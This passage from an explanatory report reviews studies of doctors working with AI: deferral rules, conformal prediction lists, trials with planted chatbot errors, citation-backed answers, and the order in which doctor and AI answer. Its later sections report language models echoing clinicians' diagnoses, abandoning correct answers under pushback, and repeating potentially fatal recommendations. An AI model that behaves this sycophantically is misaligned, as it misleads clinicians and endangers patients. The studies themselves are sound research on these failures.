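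This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that doctors should rarely see the AI's output, but the rule did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It had learned which reader was better at each finding and did not need to identify uncertain patients. There were also too few readings to train a rule for each radiologist, so the "doctor" was a combination of up to ten radiologists' answers, and no real doctor would perform exactly like that. Sun and colleagues got similar results with two larger collections of X-rays, though for these they had to simulate the doctors who used AI.

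It would be useful to test whether the 97.5% figure holds up when individual radiologists read new patients' images. Until then, the study mainly supports checking separately for each finding whether AI advice helps.

### Conformal prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty by listing several diagnoses, and conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. The hospital first chooses an error rate α, say 10%, and sets aside n past cases that the model was not trained on. For each case it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high number means the model did badly. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

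With 99 past cases and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest number. If it is 0.85, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% goes on the list. For a breathless patient with a 91% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia. For another patient with 45% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 12% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, it contains the first two, so the doctor knows which diagnoses the next test needs to distinguish.

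*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives an example from breast cancer. With a threshold of 0.860, one patient's list contained "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in their level of the protein HER2. The doctor could see that the HER2 level was uncertain and order a test for it. Across the study's tasks, the list contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong. That figure would be 100% if every list contained every diagnosis, so it means little without the length of the lists.

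The method guarantees that the list contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time if α is 10%. This guarantee, called coverage, holds even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients come from the same population as the past cases. In a study of multiple sclerosis, *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, researchers used 720 patients' hospital visits to set the threshold, and the error rate on other data was very close to the one they had chosen.

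But the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and their lists are right 95% of the time. The other 100 have a rare form and their lists are right 45% of the time. Overall coverage is still 90%, even though most of the lists for patients with the rare form are wrong. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) says that no method can guarantee coverage for each kind of patient without further assumptions, and criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for implying that conformal prediction does.

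The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases that a hospital might have used. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) warns that this matters when the set is small, although the theorem holds for any size. With 19 past cases and a target of 90%, the hospital has about an 8% chance of getting lists that are right less than 80% of the time. With 999 cases, this almost never happens.

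Rare, serious errors are hard to rule out for the same reason. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three imaging tasks. It certified a 5% limit for two of them, but there were too few severe cases to certify a 1% limit for any. Even in the simplest calculation, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 severe cases with no errors.

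### Do the lists help anyone decide?

In the largest test with people, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 600 paid participants who were not clinicians gave 42,500 answers to general classification tasks. Conformal lists made them more accurate than either no help or lists of a fixed length. The participants were not consistently faster, and in two of the three tasks the model's top answer was still more accurate than people who had its help.

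There is little evidence from medicine. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, used two language models in place of doctors, so it can't show how real doctors would respond. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists of possible classes for cervical cells with labels from several experts. The lists reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely. A doctor who keeps seeing implausible diagnoses on the list may stop reading it, much as ward staff stop reading sepsis alerts.

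Medical experts tested a related tool, a language model trained to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. According to *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts who used it on 200 cases were 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. The tool disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong initial diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 right ones. When it disagreed, the expert was therefore wrong two times out of three, but the experts seem to have made little use of this.

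### Who decides the cases that no doctor sees

Doctors may have more real control over the deferred cases than a radiologist who sees an AI's answer first, because CoDoC doesn't show them an AI opinion. But in the British simulation, readings fell from 2.1 per woman to 0.7, so for roughly two women in three the model's output would have been the decision. Doctors can't use the override that the American College of Physicians wants them to have if they never see the patient's X-ray.

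Under deferral, no doctor reviews the cases the software decides, which matters more when the software reports a normal result than when it recalls a woman for further tests. A doctor discovers a mistaken recall during those tests, but a wrong normal result goes unchecked until she has symptoms or her next screening.

For patients with the same score, the software does on average handle the cases it keeps better than a doctor would, which is the usual defence of letting it keep them. But a score can't reflect information the model never had. Suppose the woman with the cough has a tumour hidden behind her heart, and her X-ray scores 1.5%. Her own doctor knows that she has lost eight kilograms since the summer. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment made better judgements with clinical history, but under a rule that uses only the score, the software would settle her case before anyone could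 consider her weight loss. A hospital could allow for this by letting a referring doctor who has a reason to worry insist on a human reading. The software would still make the final decision in most cases.

A conformal list can deny a doctor final authority even if the doctor reviews every case. In most designs the list is advice, but *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) studies systems that require each expert to choose from the list. This can raise average accuracy by ruling out some of the experts' mistakes. At 90% coverage, though, up to one patient in ten has a diagnosis that isn't on the list, and a doctor who recognises it can't enter it.

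Deferral also makes it harder to check whether cases are still divided correctly. The rule depends on comparing doctors with the model on the same patients, but once it is in use, doctors no longer read the cases the software decides. The hospital could keep sending doctors a random share of those cases but, as with low-risk mammograms, it would need a very large sample to notice that the model had become worse.

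## Doctors who consult a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

A risk score or a list of possible diagnoses comes with little supporting argument. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, can propose a diagnosis, set out the findings for and against it and recommend the next test. Their answers sometimes include false statements, written as fluently as the true ones. Doctors usually choose whether to consult a chatbot, so they might seem to have more control over it than over an alert or a mark on an image.

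### A trial with errors in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case and use their normal reference sources, but didn't have to. The researchers offered the original recommendations to half the physicians, chosen at random, and offered the other half a set with errors planted in three of the six.

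*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

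According to the trial registration *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
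|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered accuracy on the top diagnosis by about 29 points in the other three cases, twice the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points across all six. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among physicians who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

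A chatbot that is wrong in half of all cases would be a very poor product. If it were wrong in one case in 20 and each error did the same damage, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 19 cases could easily make up for that. But no group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the results can't show how much the good advice helped or whether doctors did worse with the flawed version than they would have without ChatGPT.

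The trial also can't show what the training achieved, because, as Bihorac points out, every physician took it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, writes that the training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to keep doctors from being misled by wrong advice. Ashoo also describes a simulation from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical text by GPT-4o. They caught 15.8% of the false statements, and did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

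### Bias towards machines, or just bad advice

One objection to calling the trial's result automation bias is that it may only show the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors who get false information from any source make more mistakes, and nothing in the trial shows that they trusted ChatGPT because it was a machine. The ALS case partly supports this objection, because a physician who read about a muscle test got false evidence as well as a false opinion, and might have believed a colleague who reported the same test.

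To separate the two explanations, the trial needed a control group that received the same wrong recommendations labelled as a human specialist's. With sound advice under both labels as well, researchers could then calculate:

machine bias = (accuracy with right AI advice − accuracy with wrong AI advice) − (accuracy with right human advice − accuracy with wrong human advice)

Suppose physicians are 90% accurate with sound advice, whether it is labelled as an AI's or a specialist's, and 62% accurate with wrong advice labelled as an AI's. If they are also 62% accurate with wrong advice labelled as a specialist's, the machine bias is zero and the objection holds. If they are instead 75% accurate, wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 28 points under the AI label and 15 under the specialist label, so 13 points are due to the AI label.

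*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an older experiment that didn't use a chatbot, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI system. Inaccurate advice substantially lowered diagnostic accuracy, whether physicians thought it came from AI or from humans. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but its supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice.

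This favours the objection but doesn't completely settle the matter, because the study could have missed a modest difference between the labels, particularly among the physicians who weren't radiologists (p = 0.105). A later experiment with some of the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI, so the label can matter in some settings. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a newer randomised study, in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed a human or an AI had written them.

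Doctors may follow a chatbot's wrong advice because they are too impressed by machines, or because they defer to any confident second opinion. The harm to the patient is the same, but the reason affects which safeguards are likely to work. Warnings about the weaknesses of AI make sense in the first case, while in the second doctors need better ways to check advice in general. One model can also repeat an error in thousands of hospitals, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the people who ask.

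Gaube and colleagues suggested that doctors might be less prone to over-rely on AI if they received its advice only on request. The physicians in Qazi's study could ignore ChatGPT altogether, but its errors still did considerable damage.

However, doctors don't always follow poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. They were specialists making the kind of decisions they make at work, which may have helped them notice poor recommendations.

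### A traffic light beside each answer

The Lahore team designed a second randomised trial to test a safeguard. Its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists the trial as not yet enrolling. Fifty physicians are to diagnose six written cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations will contain errors for three of them. One group will also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

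Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above this but below 100%, and green if it is 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 60%, 85% and 95% average 80% and produce a red light, while ratings of 92%, 94% and 99% average 95% and produce an orange one. Even a green light comes with a standard warning that AI can be wrong.

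A hospital could add a light like this without taking much of a doctor's time. But the same group will get both the accuracy figure and the light, so if that group scores better, the trial won't show which of the two helped. The figure alone can only make a doctor more or less suspicious of every recommendation, including the good ones, because it isn't specific to the patient in question.

### When the models share an error

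The light helps only if the rating models detect the mistake. If all three make the same mistake, they rate the wrong recommendation highly, and the doctor sees an orange or green light beside it. According to the registration, GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendations, so one of the three models is rating its own output.

Suppose ChatGPT makes ten errors, and doctors without a light reject six of them. With a light, they reject 90% of wrong recommendations marked red and 30% of those marked orange or green. If the raters recognise all ten errors and mark them red, doctors reject nine. If the raters make seven of the same errors themselves, they mark only the other three red, and doctors reject about five (0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.8), fewer than the six they reject without a light.

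Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, much as the raters behind the traffic light do, and the graders scored weaker models too highly because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

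Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including many that the majority got wrong. A doctor might learn more from seeing that one model disagreed, and why, than from seeing only the majority's answer.

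The planned trial is a lenient test of the light, because researchers deliberately add the errors to ChatGPT's recommendations. If an error were like the one in the first trial, a capable model would probably spot that ALS is a poor fit for a patient with myasthenia antibodies, and that nobody had done the muscle test. Errors that ChatGPT made on its own would be a harder test, because those are the ones that similar models are most likely to share.

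### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A drop in average accuracy shows that wrong advice did harm, but it does not show how well doctors distinguished good advice from bad. Two other measures come closer to showing this, but both require doctors to record an answer before seeing the AI's. Neither can be calculated for the first Lahore trial, because the advice was available from the start.

- **Adoption** (formally, relative AI reliance) covers the cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
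- **Resistance** (formally, relative self-reliance) covers the cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the original answer.

A doctor who always copies the AI has 100% adoption and 0% resistance, while one who never changes an answer has 0% adoption and 100% resistance. A doctor who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the AI has about 50% of each. Reliance is appropriate when both are close to 100%. There are rival measures, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that research on whether these measures are valid across fields is still limited.

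In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both measures to test a dermatology system called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant). CORA searches treatment guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a question. If the passages seem insufficient, it searches again, up to three rounds in total. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. The list is meant to help doctors check the answer, which is harder with an ordinary chatbot.

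The study, published in August 2026, included 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

| | Right with CORA | Wrong with CORA | Total |
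|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of this large gain may come from having a second look at the question, since the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA or with ordinary reference books.

Of the 215 answers that were wrong at first, CORA was right on 171, and the physicians adopted its answer in 110 of these, an adoption rate of 64.3%. Of the 521 that were right at first, CORA was wrong on 48, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, a resistance rate of 64.6%. The other 17 account for most of the 23 answers that changed from right to wrong. In the remaining six, CORA had also given the right answer, but the physician changed it anyway.

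Chanda and colleagues point out that the physicians did not defer blindly to CORA, which would have produced high adoption and almost no resistance. The physicians did only somewhat better than a coin toss on both measures. They gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them, and refused its help about a third of the time when they needed it. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have been right on 644 of the 736 questions, or 87.5%.

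### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The results look quite different once they are split by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

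Physicians nearly always kept their own answer when CORA gave a wrong one that no citation seemed to support. If a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). They gave up their first answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and showed a supportive citation, so they could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The physicians still had reason to pay attention to the citations. Among the cases in the table, where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) with a supportive citation and 50 of 75 (67%) without one. A supportive citation is some evidence that an answer is correct, and the physicians gained far more from following such answers than they lost. But doctors most need to catch wrong answers that have plausible citations, and here they caught about a third of them.

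The counts are small. The 34.8% comes from 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. If three more physicians had kept their answers, the figure would have been 48%. The interval for the 92.0% starts at 79.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the citations caused the drop. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random; the physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure and half persuaded by CORA might, because of that doubt, both judge a passage supportive and switch to its answer. The researchers acknowledge this and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only share their topic, or contradict them.

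Other experiments make a causal effect more plausible. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case. People given examples also resisted wrong advice less than people given no explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. But written explanations made no clear difference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them.

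An accurate citation can still mislead. Suppose a chatbot recommends the antibiotic doxycycline to a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that says the drug works for rosacea. The cited passage is real and covers the right disease and drug, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, during which doctors generally avoid doxycycline. A doctor who checks only whether the source matches the claim will be reassured. Ashoo divides checking into three steps: whether the sources contain what the model attributes to them, whether the model interpreted them properly, and whether its conclusion follows for this patient. The first step is quick, but the third can take about as much work as answering the question without AI.

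The physicians in the CORA study had unusually favourable conditions for this kind of checking. The researchers used only questions for which the search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set, and highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage. A doctor in a busy clinic may not open the citations at all. Chanda and colleagues suggest that future systems should warn when a search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. The required check seems the least promising idea, because every physician in the study had to rate each citation before changing anything, and they still lost 15 of the 23 correct answers.

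## Whether the doctor or the AI gives the first opinion

In late 2023, GPT-4 did much better than doctors on a set of difficult cases, yet doctors who could use it did hardly any better than doctors who couldn't. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4. All of them had an hour for up to six written cases and could use their normal reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

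These percentages are shares of the available points, not of patients correctly diagnosed. Each case was worth 19 points, 15 of them for naming three plausible diagnoses and listing the findings for and against each one. The final diagnosis and the next steps were worth only 2 points each. A chatbot produces long lists of findings in seconds, so this scoring probably suited it.

Goh and colleagues thought better prompts might help, because they had carefully refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the result led some of the researchers to ask whether doctors would gain more if the software organised the exchange, and whether the doctor or the AI should answer first.

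### The same cases in both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians and the same six cases. They wrote detailed instructions for a GPT-4 chatbot but did not retrain it. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in each case, saw the AI's five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources, pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and then kept or revised those answers.

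The chatbot could also combine the two opinions in a table. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, with a short comment on the evidence for and against. Doctors could then question the chatbot before submitting a final answer.

| | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% | |
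| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Both groups did significantly better with AI than doctors did with ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. AI alone had the highest average, though it was not significantly different from the doctors who used it. Its score comes from just 30 answers to six cases. (The abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which is the median.)

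The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the doctor-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference (95% interval 1.1 to 16). This is the best evidence in the trial that order matters, but it is fairly weak. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a simple t-test that, unlike their main analysis, did not account for each doctor answering several cases.

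The study also had no separate group working without AI, so the 75% is the average of the doctor-first group's initial answers. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any gain from just looking at the case again, and a doctor who knows that help is coming may not try as hard the first time.

Still, those initial answers made it possible to see what the AI changed. In the doctor-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point. Nobody can count such changes in the AI-first group, because there is no record of whether a doctor who followed the AI to a wrong answer would have been right alone.

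### Anchoring on the AI and on the doctor

Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's own answer towards the first answer one sees. Everett and colleagues expected it in the AI-first group but could not measure how often it happened. To do so, they would have needed separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong, as in the Lahore trial with planted errors. When the AI is usually right, a doctor anchored on its answer scores well, so anchoring could even explain the AI-first group's small advantage.

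The researchers measured whether the doctor's opinion anchored the AI. They instructed the chatbot to analyse the case before considering the doctor's opinion, but in the doctor-first group the text it received already included that opinion. They compared 29 sets of doctors' answers with the AI's analyses. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 1 of 29 (3%) when it had received only the case. All the doctor's next steps appeared in 52% of the AI's analyses with the doctor's answers and 24% without them.

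This was an unplanned analysis of two of the six cases, but a larger one gave a similar result. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran GPT-4o repeatedly on all six cases, with and without answers that doctors had given in the trial. Including a doctor's answers raised the share of GPT-4o's lists that shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's from 8.3% to 79.4%. Telling a language model to ignore part of a text doesn't have the same effect as leaving that part out.

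### A second opinion that repeats the first

When a second opinion agrees with the first, the doctor reasonably becomes more confident. How much more depends on whether the second opinion would have disagreed if the doctor had been wrong. In the invented example below, a doctor has diagnosed 100 patients, 70 of them correctly.

| | AI that hasn't seen the diagnosis | AI that tends to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
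| Agrees with the 70 correct diagnoses | 63 | 68 |
| Agrees with the 30 wrong diagnoses | 6 | 21 |
| Chance the doctor is right when the AI agrees | 91% | 76% |
| Wrong diagnoses it disagrees with | 24 | 9 |

When the AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses agrees with the doctor, the chance that the doctor is right rises only from 70% to 76%. But the doctor can't tell the two systems apart, because both present their answer as an analysis of the case. Lopez and colleagues therefore consider this repetition more dangerous than open flattery. A doctor can discount praise from a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant, but can't tell when a diagnosis on the AI's list came from the doctor's own notes.

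They measured the damage with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then with a flawed list. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. The instructions again told the models to work independently.

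With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Much of this gain could be copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. With the flawed list, they included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often. The drop varied widely by model, with GPT-4o losing 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none. Of the recommendations that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 attempts, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

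Arguing with the model afterwards doesn't necessarily help a doctor find out who is right. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician challenge each model's diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the doctor is right.

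When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, it gave up wrong diagnoses about 27% of the time and right ones about 6% of the time. It was roughly four times as likely to change its answer when the clinician was right, so a change was evidence that the clinician was right. But it kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three out of four cases in which the clinician had the right one.

### Harm from what a plan leaves out

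Even after a correct diagnosis, a doctor can harm a patient by ordering the wrong treatment or forgetting a necessary test. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and tests in five written cases, with or without GPT-4. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that 3.7% of the responses with GPT-4 could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups.

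In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied harm in more detail, using 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of physicians rated how much each of 4,249 possible actions would help or harm the patient. Prescribing a dangerous drug counted as harm by commission, and leaving out an essential test counted as harm by omission, whether or not a machine contributed to the mistake.

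Of the 28 language models in the main comparison, the worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors. A plan that reassured the patient but took no action did worse than every model, so doing nothing is not a safe way for a doctor to avoid AI's mistakes.

A 2026 update of the paper includes a randomised trial, carried out in April 2026, with 101 generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and with any resource they wanted, including commercial medical chatbots. This produced 606 plans, 202 for each condition.

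The main score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, so it falls with errors of commission. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, so it falls with omissions. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

Suppose a patient needs three things, and leaving them out would do mild, moderate and severe harm, weighted 1, 8 and 24. A doctor who recommends only the first two has a precision of 100% but a recall of 9 out of 33, which gives a score of 43%. A doctor who recommends only the third scores 84%. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, not because anyone had found that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

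Physicians scored significantly higher in both AI conditions than without AI (adjusted p < 0.001). Their plans therefore carried less potential for harm, counting omissions as well as dangerous actions. But the improvement was small compared with the remaining gap between the physicians and the best models.

One reason is that many physicians made little use of the AI. They messaged GPT-5.4 in only a little over half of the 404 cases where they could, although in some of the other cases they used a different AI tool. Those who did consult it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more did not predict a better plan. Physicians also often left out beneficial actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. This is another example of disuse, like clinicians dismissing the sepsis alerts.

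Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice each contained useful ideas that the other lacked.

Some of the physicians' omissions may reflect how they wrote, because the grading software could count an action as missing if a physician had implied it without stating it. For example, a busy doctor might not write down that a patient should come back if a fever develops, because doctors routinely say this in the room. Eight language models also generated the list of possible actions before physicians reviewed it, so the list may have missed good ideas that only a doctor would have. The software agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which makes gross grading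 errors unlikely but doesn't rule out either problem.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans before seeing the AI's advice, and the main weakness of those plans was also omissions. The plans followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines' recommendations at first and 70.0% after the advice. In specialist cases, the figure rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. The physicians did not accept all the advice, and one rejected a recommendation to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. The study is small, but it suggests that doctors who answer first can still use AI to find what they forgot.

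### Keeping the two opinions separate

A hospital can also have the doctor and the AI each diagnose the case without seeing the other's answer. The software then shows both answers and points out where they differ. Neither trial tested this arrangement, though it seems the obvious next step after Everett's trial.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors using a highly compliant model ask for its analysis before typing in their own. This keeps the model's opinion independent, but the doctor's opinion is no longer independent if they read the analysis straight away. Hiding the output until the doctor has answered would keep both opinions independent, and may add little time. In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference of about a minute that could have been due to chance.

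If the model has to see the doctor's opinion, some precautions help. In three of the models that Lopez and colleagues tested, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to the flawed list. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Another precaution is to run a model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged across all the models. However, it kept only about 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

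A doctor and an AI that answer separately can still make the same mistake, just as two radiologists can both miss a tumour hidden by dense tissue. Separate answers also don't ensure that the doctor will choose well when the two differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed the available studies and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

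Whether the doctor or the AI goes first has so far made little measurable difference to average scores. The stronger reason for the doctor to go first is that it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital needs that record to measure, as the CORA study did, how often its doctors adopt right advice and resist wrong advice.

All these experiments used written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and decided which results to include. Everett and colleagues point out that language models may have an advantage with such cases, because their training text contains many similar ones. The physicians who rated actions for the NOHARM study were also told to ignore costs, so a slightly useful but very expensive extra scan could still count in a plan's favour.

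In a clinic, the doctor often writes the description that the AI receives. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in a breathless patient, records the cough and the fever, and never asks about the swollen calf that would point to a blood clot. Even without a diagnosis in the note, almost everything in it suggests pneumonia. Hiding the doctor's diagnosis from the model would not make its opinion independent, because the doctor's suspicion has already determined what the note includes.

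## A tool that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

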